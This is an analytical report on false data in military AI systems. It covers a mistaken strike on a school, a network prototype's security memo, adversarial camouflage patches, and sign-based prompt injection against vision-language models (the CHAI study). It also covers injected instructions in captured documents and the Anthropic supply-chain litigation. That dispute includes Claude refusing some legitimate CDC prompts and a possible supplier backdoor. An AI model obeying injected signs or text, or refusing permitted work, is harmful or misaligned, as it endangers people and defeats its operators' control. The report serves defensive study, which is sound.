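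Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the strike was American, and one of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Central Command's chief appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, and the general submitted a report in April. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had admitted responsibility and given details in less than a month.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported on the Minab strike and another US strike that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd the same day. According to Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The Los Angeles Times quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to verify the school as a military target "went beyond negligence". The mission is not a court, and Zee News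 reports that the White House rejected its findings. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had similarly treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The duty to verify a target would also apply if an enemy had forged the record. The commander could still have to explain why nobody looked at a recent photograph.

### Would the same checks catch a planted record?

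Suppose someone had deliberately put a false classification into the database. This is hypothetical, but the checks that failed at Minab give some idea of how it might happen. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so a false entry could expose a school to attack by marking it as a barracks, or protect a missile depot by marking it as a hospital.

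Checking against MIDB would offer little protection if the false entry were in MIDB itself, because other systems use it as their reference. A forgery might contradict what analysts had written elsewhere, but the 2019 remark contradicted MIDB for years without any effect. The warnings that commanders overrode were about old information, so similar warnings would not necessarily flag a new forgery. To detect one, the Pentagon would need a reliable log of changes to each entry, and preferably a second analyst to confirm them. The reporting on Minab doesn't show whether MIDB has either safeguard.

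Recent satellite imagery would have a much better chance of exposing a false record. It does not come from the target database, so an intruder who altered the record would have to make the imagery misleading too. A recent picture of Minab could have prevented the strike, since images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the schoolyard, and a playground is hard to mistake for a barracks. But a photograph can expose a false label only when the error is visible from above, and an ordinary office building looks much the same whoever works in it.

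Someone also has to study the photograph with an open mind. Later reviews of the Minab building left the old classification in place, perhaps because the reviewers started from it. The Pentagon has an optional procedure, target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and at disagreements about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether it used this procedure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Such checks need staff, but he also described targeting as a moribund career field and recalled that by 2017 he could hardly fill the jobs.

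A civilian-harm review checks who is at the site, not whether the record is genuine, so it can catch forgeries as well as mistakes. Reviewers who find children in the yard can tell that the label is wrong without knowing why. But they too rely on no-strike lists. An intruder who could alter those lists as well as the target record could weaken this check, unless the reviewers also used maps and local sources from outside the database.

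The number of targets they could cover would depend on staffing. If each target took ten minutes, which is a guess, ten people could cover 1,000 targets in about 17 hours each, or about two working days. After the cut from ten people to one, the same work would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. A proper study of a crowded neighbourhood would surely take longer than ten minutes.

Officials mention the commander's approval more than any other check, but it is the least likely to expose a forgery. Commanders rarely have their own knowledge of a building in a foreign town, so they rely on the file, and a forged file could look entirely normal. At Minab they had an explicit warning and approved the target anyway. Oliverio reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI. The critics at that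 hearing were worried about authentication, which means establishing that the information is genuine and correct. Approval establishes only that someone with authority agreed to act on it. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision was true at Minab, but human approval did not prevent the strike on the school.

The number of checks matters less than whether they are independent. If four checks each miss one false record in ten and fail independently, all four will miss only one in 10,000. But if the last three merely confirm what the first accepted, one in ten will get through. Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. At Minab, the list, the map and the approval all seem to have depended on the same entry, which would put them near the second extreme.

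A rushed headquarters tends to drop the independent checks first. Copying a classification into Maven takes no time, while getting a new photograph and having someone study it can take days. The headquarters can complete every formal step and still skip the few checks that bring in new information. The short time available for each target in the first days of the war would have mainly affected these checks.

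### Asking software to check the record

Palantir has since added tools to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. Some staff wrongly thought they already had this check in February. The tools could also catch a planted record if Maven holds other information that contradicts it.

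Whether it would have caught the Minab error depends on what the tools can read. The analyst's remark was in a system that wasn't linked to the targeting database, and Bloomberg does not report whether Maven had access to it. Software can't find an inconsistency between two records if it can read only one of them. It could also count ten feeds that all copied their label from MIDB as ten independent confirmations.

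Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar project that uses AI agents. An intruder in a military database cannot change public maps from there, but outsiders can influence what appears on the open web. An enemy might put a fake school on a public map to protect a base, and an agent that reads web pages could come across a prompt injection. These risks seem acceptable if a mismatch only sends the target back to a person and a match never counts as permission to strike.

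The new tools could also increase overreliance. Staff who expected Maven to catch errors before it had tools for doing so will probably expect even more of it now. Palantir would need to tell them which records the tools compare and how often they miss a known error. The Pentagon could measure that miss rate by putting harmless false entries into a training copy of the database and counting how many reach the approval stage.

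### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The most obvious objection is that a deliberate forger would need write access to a classified database, or control over someone who has it. The Minab record was wrong without anyone having to break in. Minab shows what a false entry can do once it is in the database, but gives no evidence that getting one in is easy.

That objection is weaker if analysts adopt claims from public sources. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* describes an anonymous account on X that wrongly identified a quarry in Yemen as an underground base of the Houthi armed movement. Days later, the United States allegedly bombed the site and killed eight people. Central Command denies that it chose the target from the posts, and the timing does not prove otherwise. The account's owner apologised for what seems to have been an honest mistake.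 If the posts did lead to the strike, a false claim would have reached a target list without anyone tampering with the database.

The two cases also differ in age. The Minab entry had been correct when the site was part of a base, so it had a history of supporting intelligence, which a new forgery would lack. An analyst who opened the file of a recently invented barracks might wonder why nobody had noticed it before. But the Minab entry had to go uncorrected through about a decade of reviews. A forgery would have to go undetected only from the day someone planted it until the strike, which could be a short time in a war that begins with 1,000 targets in a day.

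To have a school bombed, an attacker would have to be willing to kill the children in it, and most governments would gain more from hiding their own forces. They may therefore be more likely to forge an entry on the no-strike list, for example by listing a depot as a hospital so that it stays in use. This forgery would also be harder to discover, because without a strike there is no wreckage to examine and nobody investigates. For the same reason, we can learn little from the Minab case about how often this kind of error occurs.

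Investigators reported no fault in Maven, which is a good reason not to cite Minab as a failure of AI. But this is little reassurance about false data, which can cause harm even when the software works correctly.

### Telling an accident from an attack afterwards

After a mistaken strike, a headquarters has to find out whether other records are wrong in the same way. If the record was out of date, the headquarters can review other old entries. If an intruder planted it, searching by age will help little, and any record the intruder could have reached is suspect until someone checks it.

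The Pentagon's handling of Minab suggests that this could be slow. A strike assessment normally has three stages. In the last, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages were complete within a week but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources also said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned from their interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it.

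A US official told Cohen instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. That may be true, and an outside general is probably a better judge of Central Command than the agency that supplied the faulty record. But the search for other bad records is separate from assigning blame and cannot wait for it. If the Minab entry had been a forgery, US forces would have gone on choosing targets from the same database for months while the report sat at headquarters.

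## False data in military systems, from a US Army security memo to drone vision experiments

The record behind the Minab strike was wrong because it was out of date, and nobody seems to have planted it. To plant one, an enemy would have to get into a military network or feed it false data through the cameras and documents that supply it. A 2025 US Army memo describes how exposed the first version of one such network was. Researchers have also tested how well printed patterns and written signs mislead AI models from outside.

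### The Army's memo on its new battlefield network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is software that connects the US Army's soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. It will replace the system that now helps control artillery fire, logistics and airspace. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, describes NGC2's four layers. Soldiers use applications such as maps and planning tools. A data layer gives those applications a common source of data and runs AI services on that data. The other two layers are the computers that store the data and the radios and satellite links that carry it. Because the applications share a source, a false entry in the data layer could appear in all of them.

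Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a contract of about $100 million in July 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo on the prototype's security. Reuters obtained the memo, and the Reuters account appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025).

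Any authorised user of the prototype could open every application and all the data, regardless of their clearance or whether their job required it. Reuters does not say whether every user could also change the data, though Chiulli warned that users could "misuse" it.

The prototype kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment, some of which may have been harmless.

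Chiulli rated the system "very high risk" because an adversary could likely gain "persistent undetectable access". A flaw in an unchecked application could let an intruder in, the lack of access control would let the intruder go anywhere, and nobody would have a record of it. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli explaining that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. None of these reports describes an actual break-in, and the Army was testing the prototype at a base in Colorado, not using it in a war.

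The Army replied that the memo was part of a process that had worked. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the process let the service quickly sort the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He also said most problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work, according to a Particle.news summary, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had simply turned on existing features of its Lattice software that the initial prototype didn't include. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

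These replies are plausible, and none contradicts Chiulli's account of the prototype's state at the time. Luckey's explanation confirms that security features were off. Palantir's answer is consistent with the memo because the flaws Reuters counted were in other companies' applications.

The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memo itself. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), he said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that staff should raise such concerns in conversation. That may get faults fixed sooner, but it leaves no record for a later reviewer to check the fixes against.

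### Why altered data is harder to recover from than stolen data

Missing logs hamper the response to any intrusion, but they matter more when the intruder has altered data than when the intruder has copied it. After a theft, the originals are still correct. Even without a log of what the intruder read, a headquarters can assume that the enemy now knows everything the intruder could reach, and can change its codes, move its units and rewrite its plans, although this is expensive.

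After an intruder alters data, every entry they could have reached is suspect, and in the NGC2 prototype that might be all of them. A headquarters can't fight with data it can't trust, so it needs a log to find the altered entries and correct them.

Without a log, a backup is of limited help in finding forged data. Comparing yesterday's copy with today's data reveals every difference, but most differences on a battlefield are genuine because units move, and a forged change would look like the rest. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) reports that Anduril ran the system with more than 2,500 devices in an exercise in May 2026. If each device updated its position once a minute (an assumed rate), the data would change more than 150,000 times an hour.

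Logs record a forged change under the name of the person whose login the intruder stole, and an intruder with enough control may erase them. They also tend to help only after someone has become suspicious, which may be too late. Soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions in a live-fire exercise in September 2025. Anduril later boasted that the crews using its software fired "in seconds" while crews with the old equipment struggled with delays. Someone could have used those delays to question a coordinate.

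### What the Army bought next

The Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin in June 2026 to lead work on the data layer, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Palantir is providing part of the layer. The Army awarded Anduril a much larger contract on 30 September. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that it starts with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. In October the Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). The tentative goal, according to GAO, is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

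Security checks have become stricter since the memo. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a system with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that the Army has excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. Axios doesn't report what the investigation found.

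This addresses the complaint about unchecked software fairly well and suggests that the Army can now see much more of what happens on the network. But software that looks for unusual behaviour could still miss an altered coordinate, because many users and applications are supposed to change coordinates. The public accounts don't describe how NGC2 records changes to individual entries or who reviews them. GAO notes that the Army testers' report on an exercise in early 2026 still listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests.

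### Patterns that hide vehicles from aerial cameras

An enemy with no access to the network can still change what the cameras record, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a vision model fail. To design the patch, a program pastes a pattern into photographs, measures the model's confidence that they show a vehicle, and repeatedly adjusts the pattern to lower that confidence.

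Den Hollander and colleagues introduced such patches for aerial images in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020). Their best patch cut a detector's performance by 47%, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du and colleagues placed printed patches on and around real cars. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector, for example because its maker took it from a public source or because the attacker has reverse-engineered a copy. An army might get such a copy from a captured drone.

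*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives results for printed patches, which it credits to the 2021 experiment. When a car with a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on its roof was photographed from about 40 metres up, the detector's confidence averaged between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In a car park filmed by a drone at about 60 metres, confidence was as high as 75% of normal in one test. Lower confidence doesn't always hide the car, because a detector reports any object whose confidence is above a set threshold.

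In the digital tests, the detector scored 56 out of 100 on untouched images and 6 when the program pasted optimised patches onto the cars' roofs. With random patches of the same size, it scored 20, so 36 of the 50 lost points came from covering the roof at all. An attacker could do that with a tarpaulin, without any knowledge of the model.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found an even smaller benefit from the pattern itself. They simulated a decal on vehicle roofs, using only colours that a particular printer could produce. Against four object detectors, the optimised decal's success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of a control decal of the same size. The decal worked much better against some models that label every pixel of an image, but only at close range. From almost directly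 overhead, it succeeded against one such model in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

The pattern fails at a distance because the camera blurs it. In Shrestha and colleagues' standard setting, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide. At twice the distance with the same lens, it would be 18 pixels wide and lose its fine detail. Military drones usually fly far higher than 60 metres, though a powerful zoom lens restores detail, including that of the pattern. The researchers also stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and found no measurable effect, but with only 24 pairs of photographs, the test could not rule out the 12% success rate of their simulation.

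Camouflage for people may be more promising, because clothing covers more of the target. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), presented at a military communications conference in May by researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested patterns that resemble ordinary splinter camouflage on the clothes of computer-generated people. In the best case, a detector's score was 0.26 with the designed pattern, compared with 0.70 with a random pattern in the same colours. The patterns also worked against related detectors not used to design them. Swapping the colours largely removed the effect, which could be a problem for fabric that fades or gets muddy. Nobody has yet tested these patterns on real clothes.

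### Written signs that misled drones and cars

An adversarial patch exploits how a model processes shapes and colours. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, can also read words that appear in an image. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could misdirect such a model by placing a sign in front of its camera. The US Air Force's research office helped fund the work.

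The researchers gave the attacker no access to the vehicle or the model's internals. The attacker could send test images to the model and knew the standing instructions the vehicle's designers had given it. A second language model proposed short phrases, and a program searched for the wording and colours that worked across many pictures of a scene. The researchers then tested the signs on pictures not used in the search.

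In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs, and the sign was on the dangerous one. In the tracking task, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the sign was on a civilian car. In the driving task, a car had to decide what to do at places such as a crossing with pedestrians. The researchers also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car that should have stopped behind an obstacle. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the freely available InternVL. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

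| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so the raw rates overstate the sign's effect on it. GPT-4o almost never made mistakes without a sign, but signs misled it more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability. In one robot test, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could collide with something but still told it to proceed because the sign suggested that doing so was safe.

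The researchers also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight, with changing angles and light. The drone chose the safe roof in every run without the sign, but chose the dangerous one in 92% of runs with it. This is stronger evidence than the results from still pictures, since the drone had many chances to correct its choice.

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Newer models probably read signs better, which could make them easier to mislead, but they may also be better at judging whether to believe a sign. Attackers would find it much harder to test their methods on a classified military model than on a public one. That protection is weaker if the military system is an adapted public model, as in the Chinese research projects that Reuters reported.

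Among these signs, the writing on the civilian car is closer to false data because it misidentified the car. It would also deceive a person who had no other information, and armies have long painted false markings on vehicles. An instruction to drive on is closer to prompt injection, and it would fool few human drivers with pedestrians in front of them.

Making the model ignore all writing would stop both, but a military drone needs to read some of it, such as the word "ambulance" on a van. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate given the surroundings and the mission. They leave testing defences to future work.

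### Captured and uploaded documents

A language model that reads captured or uploaded documents has a similar weakness, because an instruction in those documents may override the analyst's request, as *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) explains. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) adds that the instruction can also come from a web page or database entry, and can take effect even if the request is harmless. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that draft compliance papers from technical documents, distinguishes passive attacks, which wait for a system to retrieve the text, from active ones, which send it to the system, for instance by email. An army could plant such instructions in papers it leaves behind or in messages it expects the enemy to intercept.

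The attacker therefore needs no login, only a document that someone will collect. But the attacker probably doesn't know which model will read it, what the analyst will ask or whether the attempt worked, so a precise aim, such as moving a particular target, is unlikely to succeed. A cruder aim, such as keeping one unit out of summaries, is more realistic, and an army could try it in thousands of documents with little effort.

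The harm depends mostly on what the model is allowed to do. If it only writes summaries, the worst result is a misleading summary, which an analyst can compare with the original. If it can also search other databases, update records or send messages, attackers could use injected instructions to misuse those permissions, as they have done with coding agents. A military could limit the damage by preventing the model that reads enemy documents from changing anything, and by linking each statement in a summary to the page it came from. Page links expose invented statements but not omissions, so a person would still need to read important documents.

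### Would these attacks work in a war?

There appears to be no public case of anyone using an adversarial patch, a misleading sign or a prompt injection against a military AI system in war. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, states that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the attacks don't work. A headquarters whose software misses a vehicle may never find out, and an army that found a good method would keep it secret.

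DARPA's SABER programme is building a team that attacks the US military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers know various ways to attack such systems but have not fully explored how an enemy could combine them. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes a four-month planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises and repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA does not seem to have published any results.

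The best evidence so far on field conditions comes from researchers who tried printed patches, and it is mostly discouraging for attackers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested printed patches against overhead detectors. According to Shrestha and colleagues' summary, the attack was substantially harder than under the conditions of earlier studies. A separate report from RAND, where most of Hartnett's team worked, concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge about the target system and cheaper methods often work better. For example, an army can hide a tank under a net or use an inflatable rubber tank as a decoy, as armies did in the Second World War.

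This is a good argument against expecting patches to replace nets, but it is less reassuring about deception in general, because old-fashioned decoys also fool AI. Automation may even make some decoys more useful. If software marks a dummy launcher, an analyst looks at the picture before anyone fires and may spot the fake. But perhaps nobody looks at a real launcher the software has missed, because analysts have too much footage to check everything it passes over.

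RAND also recommends combining different kinds of sensors and images of different resolution. A pattern printed to fool an ordinary camera will probably not affect radar. The benefit depends on how the system combines their results. Suppose an enemy can fool each of two sensors 30% of the time, independently. If both sensors must agree before the system reports a target, a decoy succeeds only when it fools both, or 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But a hidden vehicle escapes if either sensor misses it, or 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If one detection is enough, a decoy succeeds 51% of the time and a hidden vehicle escapes 9% of the time. A headquarters could require agreement before a strike but look again after a single detection.

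Extra sensors don't help against an intruder who changes the data after the sensors have reported it, which is one reason to worry more about the network than about printed patches. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) observes that, for someone who already has access, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical tricks against the model. An intruder can also choose which coordinate to change and what to change it to, which gives more control than a printed patch that may or may not hide a vehicle from the detector. The intruder has to get in first, but in the first NGC2 prototype any user's login might have been enough.

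## The Anthropic case and whether a supplier could alter a military model

The company that supplies an AI model shapes its behaviour before the military receives it, so unlike an intruder, the supplier does not have to get into a military network to change how the model behaves. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply-chain risk, partly on the grounds that the company could alter its model. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. The litigation produced sworn evidence about what a supplier can change in a model on a classified network, and the government eventually gave up part of its claim.

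### The terms Anthropic would not drop

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

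That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

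The dispute escalated after an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

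On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. On the 27th, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

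Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

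Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in 10 U.S.C. 3252, and that the government had retaliated against it for its public statements and given it no chance to respond beforehand. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation, under 41 U.S.C. 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

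The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq, and in October a spokesperson confirmed that it had stopped using the company's products. Michael gave a narrower answer on CNBC on 20 November, which did not rule out every use of Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do.

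Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse's article appeared on 20 November.

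For now, the section 4713 ban stands and Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other ban. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that to apply the section 4713 ban broadly, the Pentagon must post a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, and it had not done so by mid-October.

### What a supplier can change, and when

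A supplier has the most control before delivery, when it chooses the training data and decides which requests the model should refuse. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that check requests as they arrive and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

The usage policy for Claude Gov was purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The two prohibitions therefore relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow them. To make the model itself refuse such work, Anthropic would have to train it to do so before delivery.

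A supplier's next opportunity to alter a model is an update. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that Anthropic must train a new model to update Claude, completely replacing the old one, whereas a company can patch ordinary software by changing a few files. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone can use it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with set baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

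Tests of this kind should catch most open refusals. If a model wrongly refuses one in every 10,000 requests, a test of 30,000 similar requests has about a 95% chance of producing at least one refusal (1 − 0.9999^30,000). But the test will miss a backdoor planted by a dishonest supplier or an outsider if none of the prompts contains its trigger.

Anthropic loses control of the model once it is running on the classified network. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public-sector work, stated in a sworn declaration that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same in April, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

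Michael had argued the opposite in the four-page memo that justified the designation, warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found nothing in the government's record that described how the company could do either. A deployed model is static, so it does not learn from new data. It can still become outdated without any interference, for example if an enemy fields a missile that did not exist when Anthropic trained it.

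In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In Washington, it abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

None of this evidence covers the software around the model, such as Palantir's platform in Maven, which could change even if the model did not.

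### Why the D.C. Circuit found training enough

The majority ruled that the Pentagon did not need to show Anthropic could access a deployed model. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain, it was enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

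The judges relied on two kinds of evidence. One was that Claude had refused tasks from government users. In the best-documented case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC was using the commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem once it knew. The case is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war, but it shows that training can stop a government agency from doing legitimate work even when the supplier does not want to obstruct it.

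Steptoe and Lin describe the dispute over the overseas operation differently. Steptoe reports that the government introduced evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. According to Lin, one executive asked a question, the company did not try to stop anything, and Amodei gave an assurance that it did not object. These accounts support very different conclusions about how likely Anthropic was to interfere, and the public record doesn't give the executive's exact words.

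The Pentagon's conduct also fits poorly with its case. It required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months and used the model in the war with Iran. Lin thought the government's continued dealings with the company were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. They would be more consistent with a narrower fear that the next version might be sabotaged, since the Pentagon had already tested the copy it was using and Anthropic could not change that copy.

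If the Pentagon was worried about that, it could have kept the tested copy and rejected any replacement it did not trust. This would have worked poorly in the long term, because the model would soon have fallen behind its competitors and kept any refusals it already had. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority accepted the Pentagon's decision to make a "clean break" rather than undertake a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude. Lin, by contrast, found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered less intrusive measures.

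She also pointed out that the wrong official had assessed the risk. Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract. The record also contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's testing of each model would fail to find hidden biases.

### An "adversary" or "any person"

The two courts could disagree about the result without directly contradicting each other because the two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

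| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
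| Result for Anthropic | Won | Lost 2–1 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts. Congress passed it out of fear that suppliers might put counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. A company that openly states its contract terms is not acting covertly, and Lin found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would turn to secret sabotage. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute her reading of section 3252.

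The majority read "manipulate" in section 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports this definition from Anthropic's petition, which quotes the opinion. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how Claude operates. Katsas therefore called manipulation a "certainty", according to RedState, although he had no reason to doubt that the company had "noble intentions".

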